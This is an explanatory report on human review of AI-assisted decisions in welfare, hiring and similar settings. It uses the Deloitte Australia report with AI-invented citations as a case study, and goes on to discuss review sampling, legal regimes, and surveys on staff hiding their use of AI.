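# Human review of AI-assisted decisions: catching undeclared machine work and wrongful exclusion

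## What the two errors are and how they arise

Human review of AI-assisted decisions means that a person checks what software has produced before an organisation acts on it, or soon enough afterwards to correct any mistakes. A decision is AI-assisted if it has real consequences for someone and software produced a score, recommendation, draft or piece of evidence for it. Welfare agencies, health insurers and employers make such decisions. In one recurring error, staff submit machine work as their own, so nobody checks it as machine work. In the other, software rejects applications from people who are entitled to what they asked for.

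### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework and find out whether its software followed the law. The framework is a partly automated system that suspends or cancels the welfare payments of unemployed people who miss their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* deals with cancellations that may have been unlawful. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and some press accounts say it was published that month, but the department's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* gives the publication date as 14 August.

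About a week later, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read a passage in Deloitte's report crediting Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside Crawford's field. He concluded that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The book did not exist, and *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* (Patrick) counts ten references to it.

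Rudge then found a worse problem in Deloitte's quotation of a federal judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. The quotation, attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26, said, in effect, that officials must have evidence that a debt is owed. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), the judge's orders contain no such words and no paragraph 25 or 26. The case had ended in consent orders, without a judgment to quote from, and Deloitte had also misspelt the judge's name.

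On 22 August Deloitte wrote to its client that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Deloitte did not mention AI in that letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. On 2 September the firm explained, in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) has since released, that staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for a different task, analysing computer code.

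Deloitte also wrote on 2 September that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department (2025), replied six days later that no one had ever told the department that AI caused them, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte withdrew its statement on 12 September, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. A department spokesperson later confirmed to the trade publication CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000.

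A corrected report went online on 3 October, with new footnotes, a rewritten *Amato* passage and a note on the use of AI. According to HCAMag, the note covers only the tool that the client had approved. In December 2025, officials told senators that the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers (Bloomberg Law, *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*, 2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its download page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

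Deloitte has maintained throughout that none of this affects its findings. That is plausible for several findings about the software itself. Financial Express' *Deloitte admits to using AI in $440k report* (2025) lists system defects and poor traceability between the system's rules and the legislation. Whether the code matches the legislation does not depend on the nonexistent law book that the report cited.

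Deloitte's replacement references, however, are weak evidence for the legal argument, because the firm seems to have found them after making its claims. Rudge noticed that in places five or more new references had replaced a single false one. Janina Boughey, co-author of two of the replacement works, told the Australian Financial Review that the firm's statements did not seem to come from a reading of them.

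### Attribution error and exclusion error

An attribution error is a false record of who or what did a piece of work, especially machine work that a person presents as their own. The imaginary book was an error of fact. The attribution error was the client's belief, which Deloitte did nothing to correct, that the firm's own people had prepared those citations. Either error can occur without the other. A flawless AI summary under an analyst's name is still an attribution error, while an invented reference in a draft labelled "machine-written, unchecked" is only an error of fact.

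The label matters even when the content can be checked, because nobody checks everything and readers use authorship to decide where to look. A scholar who cites a book has nearly always at least seen it, so a sensible reader of scholarly work worries about the page number or the interpretation. A language model can produce a title, a publisher and a page range for a book that nobody wrote, so a reader who does not know that a model was involved will look for the wrong faults.

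An exclusion error is refusing, removing or filtering out a person who meets the rules. Its opposite, an inclusion error, is accepting a person who does not meet them. An adverse decision is any refusal, reduction, removal or penalty, whether right or wrong.

The term "exclusion error" comes from the study of welfare targeting, where researchers count the eligible households that a programme misses as well as the ineligible ones that it pays. In psychology, "attribution error" means the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character and overlooking their circumstances, but this report does not use the term in that sense. The report pairs the two errors because both can appear in the same file, in front of the same reviewer, and both tend to get through the checks that organisations already have. The pairing is not an established classification.

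### The path of an output

In a hypothetical claim for a disability benefit, the claimant's hospital letter is in the agency's archive under a former surname, so the file that the software reads does not include it. Here the exclusion error starts before any model runs. In other claims it starts in the model, because someone set the threshold too high or never updated a rule after the law changed.

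The model scores the claim as too weak and drafts the reasons, correctly noting that the file contains no medical evidence. Deloitte's input was a prepared summary of *Amato* with an instruction to shorten it, and the firm says its use of AI tools led to inaccurate output. Neither text involves an attribution error yet, because whoever is looking at the screen knows where the words came from.

That changes when a caseworker pastes the draft reasons into the decision form, edits a phrase and signs. The form has no box for saying that software wrote them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and training alone does not prevent it. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had received training in responsible use of AI, but acknowledged that staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about such use.

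The team leader then signs off what looks like a colleague's assessment of the medical evidence, after checking what one checks in a colleague's work, such as the dates and the paragraph of the rules. Something very similar happened with Deloitte's draft. Three days before delivery, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent the firm a list of twelve faults in the footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had read closely enough to spot stray spaces inside web addresses, but did not question in the list whether the cited works existed. A client who thought that specialists had compiled the references had little reason to do so.

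Deloitte's internal check also failed, and the firm has described the failure in two ways. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. In an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth, since the firm would need a better review method if staff checked carefully and still missed invented books, but someone to enforce the review if they hardly checked at all.

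The claimant then receives a refusal letter with an officer's name under the reasons, and naturally concludes that a person read the hospital letter and judged it insufficient. Some claimants appeal. Others are too ill to appeal, do not know that they can, or believe the refusal letter, and their files close exactly as they would after a correct refusal. This makes an exclusion error harder to detect than an inclusion error, since it leaves no payment in the accounts for somebody to query later and often no complaint.

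People can also stay silent for innocent reasons. In October 2025 the secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations argued that many people whose payments had stopped after they lost touch with employment services may not have been harmed, since a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having work three months later. That may be true of the majority, but it does not account for the rest, and having work three months later does not show whether a person was owed money when the payments stopped.

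The Deloitte report was exposed by a kind of luck, because it was public and reached a reader who knew the supposed author's work. (Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (2025) covers a later allegation about a report for a Canadian provincial government.) Most benefit files never reach a reader like Rudge. A provenance record, meaning the stored drafts, prompts, sources and edits that show how a piece of work was made, gives an ordinary reader some of the same advantage. It would also help settle a continuing dispute about the Deloitte report. After seeing the replacement references, Burton Crawford was not convinced that the original report had simply cited the wrong publications, and Deloitte described its prompts to the Department of Finance without reproducing them.

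### What a check catches

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it leaves out, without enough checking. A team leader shows this bias by looking for reasons to agree with a low score, or by never asking about a hospital letter because the software did not list it as missing. Experimenters have measured the effect, and warnings are one possible response to it. But a warning about machines cannot help a reader who thinks a colleague wrote the text. People trust undeclared machine work as they would trust an expert's work, which is a different problem and calls for disclosure first.

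Two numbers describe how well a reviewer, or a detection tool, does the job. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Here are invented counts for a reviewer who looks at 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 60 | 40 | 100 |
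| Sound refusals | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Even with that low rate, most of the flagged cases (90 of 150) are sound, because sound refusals are much more common than mistaken ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this reviewer judges 870 of the 1,000 cases correctly, whereas a reviewer who accepted every refusal would be right about 900 and find no errors.

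Counting appeals does not solve the problem. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions changed in the person's favour. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people appeal and 10 win. The overturn rate is 50%, but 90 wrong refusals still stand.

Sensitivity is hard to measure in real work because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. One remedy is to place known errors, called seeded errors, in the review queue and see whether reviewers catch them. The Deloitte affair produced a similar test by accident. After the story broke, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had the references checked line by line. In five footnotes, Deloitte had cited a 2017 ombudsman's report as number 3 of that year when it was number 2. The check flagged three of these footnotes and passed the other two as accurate, even though its only purpose was to find faulty references. Five footnotes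 are far too few to estimate sensitivity.

### Who does the checking

A reviewer is a person who checks an individual output or decision and can change it. Meaningful human involvement requires a person with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different decision. The team leader in the invented claim had the authority and perhaps the competence, but did not have the hospital letter, so could hardly have decided otherwise.

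A review board is a standing group that examines selected cases or patterns of error and advises on or decides the outcome. A board that reads the files of forty claimants with missing letters can notice that all forty had changed their names, a pattern that a reviewer who sees only one of those files would miss.

An appeal body is separate from the original decision-maker and reviews a decision when the affected person asks it to. In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal does this for welfare payments. It can correct a wrongful refusal only if the person appeals.

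An outside auditor tests a system or a sample of its decisions against a stated standard and reports its findings, normally without changing anybody's result. A document's title doesn't prove that such an audit took place. In June 2025 Deloitte delivered its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the report with the false references. Its opening pages state that the work was advisory, that Deloitte had not carried it out under Australia's auditing and assurance standards, and that it therefore expressed no opinion under them.

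## Choosing which outputs people review

Few organisations can have a person properly examine everything their software produces, so somebody has to choose what people review. A workable approach is to list every point where software can narrow a person's options, rate the harm each could do, and then decide which cases people will review there: all of them, those ranked most doubtful, a random sample, or none.

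### Listing and rating the points

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) arrange the uses of AI in American unemployment insurance along a spectrum. At one end, software turns scanned forms into text. Further along, it summarises documents, checks draft decisions for errors, sets the order in which officials take cases and answers claimants' questions. At the far end, it flags suspected fraud, proposes a decision or decides alone. A person can lose out at almost any of these points. For example, a chatbot that misstates the rules can persuade someone eligible not to apply, and that person will not be counted in the refusal figures.

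The list should also include software that nobody thinks of as making decisions, such as a routine that closes a claim as incomplete after 14 days. General-purpose drafting tools belong on it too. Deloitte's client had approved an AI tool for analysing code, so a list of approved tools would not have shown that AI had worked on the citations.

Severity is what the person stands to lose. The UK's data protection regulator, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, tells organisations to consider effects on finances, work, health, education, housing and essential services, among others. Reversibility is how far a later correction would make up the loss. Back pay restores a benefit but not a tenancy that the claimant lost while waiting for it. The third rating is the number of people affected. An invented benefits agency might fill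 in its list like this:

| What the software does | Severity | Reversibility | People a week | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a payment | High | Poor, if rent depends on it | 300 | Every case, before the payment stops |
| Refuses a new claim | High | Fair, if the person appeals | 10,000 | Ranked and random cases |
| Closes a claim as incomplete | High | Good, but few people ask | 2,000 | Ranked and random cases |
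| Gathers documents for the file | Usually low, sometimes decisive | Good, if anyone notices | 30,000 | Random cases |
| Sorts post by language | Low | Good | 30,000 | None, because staff see mistakes at once |

Multiplying the ratings into a single score can rank a trivial nuisance to 30,000 people above 300 evictions. Organisations should base the minimum level of review on severity and reversibility, and use the number of people affected to decide how to deliver it. Where the same output matters greatly to some people and little to others, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

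Martin and colleagues argue that regulators should vary the amount of process between uses of AI instead of attaching the same safeguards to all of them. They start from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits in which the US Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra procedure against the burden on government. For example, if claimants could opt out of software that merely looks for blank boxes on a form, the agency would have to run a second, manual system, and everybody would wait longer. They also point out that the manual system isn't a safe default, since nearly half of the 2022 refusals in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, involved a wrong decision by an official or lacked proper notice.

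That argument is persuasive against blanket rules but less persuasive about how to measure risk, because the article grades tools largely by their autonomy and treats document search as nearly harmless. In the invented disability claim described earlier, if a search tool had missed the hospital letter, that error would have settled the outcome before any model scored the claim. The consequences for the person when a tool fails are a better measure of risk than how much the tool seems to decide.

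### Earlier filters, refusals and approvals

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and software passes 50 to a recruiter, who reads them all carefully and overrules the software's ranking on ten. Those 50 people have had a fair hearing, but nobody has considered the other 950, and reviewing the shortlist cannot bring back a good candidate the software left out. This also matters legally for British employers. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a decision counts as automated unless a person is genuinely involved and can influence it before it takes effect. By that test the 950 rejections are automated, because no person was involved in them.

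The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a person may take the final decision after a series of automated steps has already constrained it. One example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly.

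The remedy is to have reviewers check the filtering itself. For every stage, the organisation should record how many people entered, how many dropped out and how many of the dropouts a person looked at. These records make it easy to see when nobody is checking the dropouts, as in the recruitment example.

Many organisations have staff review every refusal but only some approvals. The law is sometimes a reason for this. In the United States, for instance, private Medicare plans must have a clinician review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity before they issue it. In the UK, the law-enforcement provisions in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) treat a legal effect as significant only when it is adverse. Another reason is that wrong refusals are harder to find afterwards than wrong approvals.

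A rule that covers only refusals would miss other adverse decisions. An award at too low a rate looks like an approval. If refusing a claim requires a half-hour review and closing it as incomplete requires none, staff under pressure have a reason to close more claims. The rule should therefore cover every adverse decision, including reductions and closures. The sample should also include a few approvals, partly to catch claims that were wrongly approved and partly because a reviewer who sees only refusals cannot notice that an almost identical claim succeeded.

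### What the law requires

Legal regimes differ most in how human involvement affects the rules that apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of it and California's privacy regulations, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved. The EU AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and US federal guidance apply whether or not a person approves the result, and they require human oversight as one of several duties.

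| Rules | What they cover | Effect of human involvement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision outside the article | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Decisions with the same effects and no meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the articles | In force since 5 February 2026, with guidance in draft |
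| California privacy regulations | Businesses' decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care | Takes the technology outside the rules | Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including those for jobs, credit and public benefits | Mandatory, and other duties remain | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decisions that a system makes or helps to make | A person must take the final decision at the two higher of four impact levels | In force |
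| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Mandatory, and other duties remain | Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions, which the European Commission has proposed to loosen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day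 later that three-way EU negotiations still lay ahead, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions also applies earlier in the process than its wording suggests. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Having a person sign off at the end therefore does not necessarily exempt the process from the restriction.

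In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on fully automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may usually let software decide alone if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. For example, an agency that automates disability claims needs either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal ground.

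The ICO expects meaningful human involvement to include a suitably trained person who assesses the decision, takes account of the relevant data and has the discretion and authority to change it. This must happen for every decision before it takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. These expectations are still in draft, and on 13 November 2026 the ICO described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the rules cover an extremely narrow set of decisions.

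California's test is similar to the British one. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. The regulations apply only to businesses, so they don't cover a state benefits office.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can detect anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the competence, training, authority and support to do so. Neither article requires a person to check each benefit or job decision. Both were due to apply to systems for jobs and credit in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards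 and slow preparation by national authorities.

Canada's directive is closest to the rating exercise above, since its four impact levels depend on how serious the effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. The American memorandum uses a single threshold, the "principal basis" test, so an agency could argue that a score was only one of many considerations.

Britain and Canada would differ in how they treat a caseworker who signs a software-generated refusal after two minutes' review. In Britain the agency would want to show that the review was meaningful, because the rules on automated decisions would then not apply. In Canada the directive would apply anyway, and at the higher impact levels the agency would have to show that the caseworker really made the decision. Any law that exempts decisions with human involvement gives organisations a reason to overstate that involvement.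 The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

None of the six regimes sets a minimum time per case. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, comes closest by advising that reviewers get a manageable caseload and enough time for it.

### How far ten reviewers go

Suppose the invented agency's software refuses 10,000 new claims a week with no caseworker involved, and that examining one file properly takes 30 minutes. Examining them all would take 5,000 hours a week. The agency has ten reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for reviewing, which gives it 300 hours, enough for 600 files, or 6% of the refusals.

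Reviewing every file would take 167 reviewers. Managers could instead tell the ten reviewers to get through all 10,000 files, at 1.8 minutes each. This would be worse than leaving most files unreviewed, even though it would look more careful, because each refusal would carry the name of an official who had not really considered it. The agency would create thousands of these attribution errors a week.

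Under the ICO's draft interpretation, decisions on the 9,400 unexamined files are still solely automated, even though people examine the other 600. The agency therefore needs a lawful way to refuse people by software alone, with the safeguards that go with it. Sampling is an additional quality check. A Canadian federal agency could not use this arrangement if the refusals fell into one of Canada's two higher impact levels.

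### What ranking can find

If people can review only 600 refusals, the obvious choice is the 600 most likely to be wrong. Three studies from 2026 test versions of this idea. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports the most impressive result. Its method changes the sex, race and age in a candidate's record to those of the advantaged group, then scores the record again. A candidate counts as harmed if the software rejected the original record but would have advanced the altered one. Reviewers start with the decisions whose scores changed most. Reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for random review.

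On the main dataset, that means opening about 730 of 14,653 files to find roughly 73 of 132 people. Further files are much less likely to turn one up, so finding 80% of the 132 takes 34% of the files. The data came from a census rather than job applications, with an income above $50,000 standing in for selection, and Barach trained the scoring model that the method then audited. A second dataset came from criminal justice.

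A more serious problem with the 55% is that the rescoring test itself defines who was harmed, so an auditor who can run the test and knows the pass mark can list all 132 people without any ranking. The figure shows how well the size of a score change sorts cases that the same calculation has already identified. It doesn't show how many wrongly rejected people the method would find if the fault lay elsewhere, such as in a rule that penalises career breaks. Barach acknowledges that the audit misses any stand-in for sex, race or age that it hasn't been set up to check.

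A more common approach is to send people the cases the model seems least sure about. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as prompt wording. Human coders had already labelled the questions. In every set-up, Yorke flagged any answer with an extracted confidence score below 0.99.

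The eight set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but the rule flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of answers. For the agency with 600 reviews a week, that would mean between 90 and 4,100 flagged refusals. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of answers, including about two thirds of those that differed from the human coding, based on the published accuracy figures. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule flagged only about 2% of the answers that differed.

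Yorke cautions that the confidence score in that second case may come from a point in the text before the model had reached an answer. The study tested one model on topic labels and involved no reviewers. Even so, a manager who hears that "uncertain cases go to a person" should ask how the software measures uncertainty and what share of cases it sends for review. A supplier could empty the review queue by changing a prompt, without anyone deciding to review less.

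In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a case need human judgment. They had language models score about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021 on ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour, then tried to predict the average mark human reviewers had given each paper. Predictions from the AI scores alone were typically off by about 0.7 points. Adding human judgment on one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to below 0.55. With the two GPT models, human judgment on two or three aspects was enough to match predictions from the full human reviews, while four or five were enough with a weaker Gemini model.

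One counterintuitive result is that asking people about the aspects where they were likely to disagree most with the AI worked less well than asking about the aspects that most improved the prediction. Asking about a disagreement that barely affects the outcome is a poor use of a reviewer's time.

If this carried over to benefits, reviewers could check the two or three elements that usually decide a claim and get through far more than 600 files. But it may well not carry over. A language model derived the human scores from finished reviews, so nobody answered a partial set of questions. The target was the mark that reviewers gave, which may not be the mark a paper deserved. A short list of fixed questions also works only if it covers the deciding fact. A reviewer who checks whether the software read the medical evidence correctly may never ask whether a letter is missing.

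### Blind spots, and how to divide the 600

The missing letter is also the main objection to ranking. If the model never received the letter, its file contains no reason to doubt the refusal, and a ranking based on the same file will reflect the same confidence. The EDPS notes that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits, and that even one that detects its uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over. Running a model several times and looking for disagreement doesn't help much either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had given another. The coders may have been wrong on some of those, but a reviewer who checked only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would not have looked at any of them.

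Better ranking can reduce the problem, especially if it uses information the decision model lacked, such as returned post or a recent change of name. But ranking can't remove the problem, because somebody has to think of each signal first. So some of the 600 reviews should go to cases chosen at random.

The division might lead reviewers to miss some wrong refusals. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong and that reviewers recognise every wrong one they open. Suppose too that the ranking is good, so that 25% of its top 400 cases are wrong and 15% of the next 200.

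| Ranked cases | Random cases | Wrong refusals found by ranking | Found at random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The agency reviews ranked cases to correct as many wrong refusals as possible this week. If it moves 200 reviews to random cases, about 20 fewer people will have a wrong refusal corrected, and the agency should be able to say what it gets in return.

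Reviewing some refusals at random can reveal errors that the ranking misses. Suppose 100 of each week's refusals involve people whose evidence is under a former surname, and the ranking never selects them. Without random cases, reviewers will never see one. If they review 200 random refusals a week, which is 2% of the total, they will see two of these cases in an average week. There is about a 13% chance of seeing none in a given week, but only about a one in 3,000 chance of seeing none in four weeks. Reviewers still have to recognise the problem, which is easier if someone compares the files.

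Random cases also let the agency estimate how many of all its refusals are wrong and test whether the ranking works. If randomly chosen refusals are wrong about as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking adds nothing. Martin and colleagues also recommend regular random samples because officials who keep deciding cases keep the skill to do it.

The agency should draw the 200 random cases first, so that they represent all 10,000 refusals, and take the ranked cases from the remainder. Reviewers should receive the two sets mixed together and unlabelled, or they will look harder at the files they expect to be wrong. While the ranking is untested, 300 of each is more sensible than 400 ranked and 200 random. The agency can move reviews towards the ranked cases as evidence for the ranking grows, but it should never stop reviewing random cases entirely, because a change in the software or in the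 people applying can cause new errors that the ranking misses at any time.

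## Checking whether staff have passed off machine work as their own

Reviewing a sample of refusals can show that a decision was wrong, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the reasons for it. Finding that out takes separate checks, partly because staff often have a motive to keep quiet about using AI.

### How common concealment is

Researchers at Melbourne Business School, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Euronews (2025) reported that 57% of employees in the survey had hidden their use of AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* words the result differently, saying that over half had avoided revealing when they used AI and had presented AI-generated content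 as their own. These are different acts, since someone who has a chatbot tidy a paragraph and doesn't mention it has avoided revealing AI use but has hardly passed off machine work. The survey also found that 66% had used AI output without evaluating it, which is more worrying for a reviewer.

A second survey seems to show that the problem is shrinking. According to WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), 32.5% of American workers who use AI had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. WalkMe, a subsidiary of SAP, sells software that guides staff through workplace applications. Its pollster questioned 1,000 people in July 2025 and 2,037 in June 2026, so the 16-point fall is too large to be sampling error.

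The fall may still not be real. WalkMe (2025) gave no figure for passing off work, but reported that 49% had "claimed not to use AI to avoid judgment". SAP (2025) described the same 49% as people who had hidden their use. Since 48.7% rounds to 49%, WalkMe has either compared answers to different questions or described one question in three ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, treated the fall as real.

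In other polls, the results depend heavily on the question. Nearly 80% of 1,006 American knowledge workers told the software company Atlassian in spring 2026 that they were entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI. But a person can be open about using AI in general and still sign a particular document that a model wrote. *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, in The Next Web, covers a poll of 7,200 adults that the AI platform Use.AI published in July 2026. In that poll, 46% said they would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name, but 54% thought other people should.

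These percentages are the share of people who have ever passed off machine work as their own, or would do so, not the share of documents that contain undeclared machine work. If a third of an agency's staff each passed off one document in 20, fewer than 2% of its documents would be affected. This difference matters a great deal when the agency interprets the results of detection software.

The surveys are more useful on motives. Half the employees in the Melbourne study feared being left behind if they didn't use AI, and only two in five said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI. In WalkMe's 2026 poll, 51% said their manager or team expected more output in the same time because of AI. Staff in that position feel pressure to use the tools and may not know whether they are allowed to.

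### What people lose by declaring

Staff also have reason to expect that admitting AI use will count against them. In a 2026 Atlassian experiment, 961 American knowledge workers evaluated the same email summarizing a business proposal, from the same hypothetical colleague. Only a short note about how the colleague had done the work varied. Participants who read a note disclosing AI use were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague as ten times lazier, but that ratio is harder to interpret because it could come from a very small starting figure.

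When the reason given in the note was that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% would recommend the person, compared with 51% when the reason was that AI had helped the team and the client. Both did worse than a colleague who didn't mention AI.

The laziness penalty almost disappeared in workplaces that celebrate AI use, and Atlassian concludes that culture is the real remedy. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because Atlassian controlled which note people read but not where they worked. People in enthusiastic workplaces may have thought well of AI users anyway.

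*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when somebody else exposed the use.

A voluntary declaration rule therefore penalises the staff who follow it. Making the declaration compulsory helps if everyone completes it for every document, even when they used no AI, because a missing declaration is then easy to notice. But if Schilke and Reimann are right, staff who declare AI use will still be penalised. The organisation can limit the damage by keeping declarations with the case file, where reviewers need them, and out of performance appraisals. Managers should complete the same form for their own work. A false declaration should have more serious consequences than the use it conceals, or staff who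 expect a penalty either way will risk making one.

### Permitted, forbidden and unchecked use

An organisation should decide what it is looking for before it checks anyone's work, because "undisclosed AI use" covers kinds of conduct that call for quite different responses. One document can involve all of them.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted but undeclared use | A caseworker uses the approved drafting tool and declares nothing | Correct the record and check the text as machine work |
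| Forbidden use | A caseworker pastes a claimant's medical history into a public chatbot | Deal with the breach of the rules, even if the text is perfect |
| Unchecked use | A caseworker declares the tool but signs without reading the draft | Examine the decision again, because the declaration doesn't make it sound |

In 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, published an investigation of a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker had entered sensitive personal information into the chatbot. The report contained inaccurate information and understated the risk to the child. It presented a doll, which the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes, as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys.

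The regulator found that the errors did not change the outcome for the child, but still ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff. The department had no specific rules on such tools at the time, so checking only whether the worker had broken an AI policy would have found nothing. The breach concerned the department's duties to keep personal information secure and accurate. A declaration alone would not have prevented the disclosure to the chatbot, although it might have led a supervisor to read the passage about the doll more carefully.

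### A declaration that a reviewer can use

The cheapest check is to ask. A tick-box marked "AI used" gives a reviewer almost no help, because it covers everything from spelling to the whole argument. A useful form asks for the tool, the task, the parts affected and what the author verified. Here are two ways of completing it for the same invented refusal:

| Question | Vague answer | Specific answer |
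|---|---|---|
| Which tool? | AI assistant | The agency's drafting tool, current version |
| For what task? | Help with drafting | Writing the reasons from the case file |
| Which parts? | Various | Paragraphs 4 to 7 |
| What did the author verify? | Checked | Dates, against the claim form; medical evidence not opened |

A reviewer who reads the specific answers knows to open the medical evidence first. "Not opened" is the hardest answer to get from staff, who will give it only if the usual response is for somebody to open the evidence.

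The form should cover every AI tool, whether or not it was approved, since the AI note in Deloitte's corrected report covered only the one its client had approved. If staff must also declare spellcheckers and search engines, nearly everyone will answer yes and reviewers will stop reading the answers. A reasonable rule is that staff declare any tool that supplied wording, facts, sources or analysis.

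A declaration records what the author was prepared to sign, but it can't establish that the answers are true. It is still useful because someone who wrote "no AI used" above a machine-written assessment has made a false statement, whereas someone who said nothing may have misunderstood the rules.

### What the provenance record can prove

A reviewer can check a caseworker's declaration against the provenance record. Suppose the caseworker declares that a tool only corrected the grammar. If the stored prompt is a request for reasons to refuse the claim, and the tool's answer matches the signed text almost word for word, that is strong evidence that the declaration is false. If the record shows instead that the caseworker wrote three drafts and the tool shortened the last, it supports the caseworker's account.

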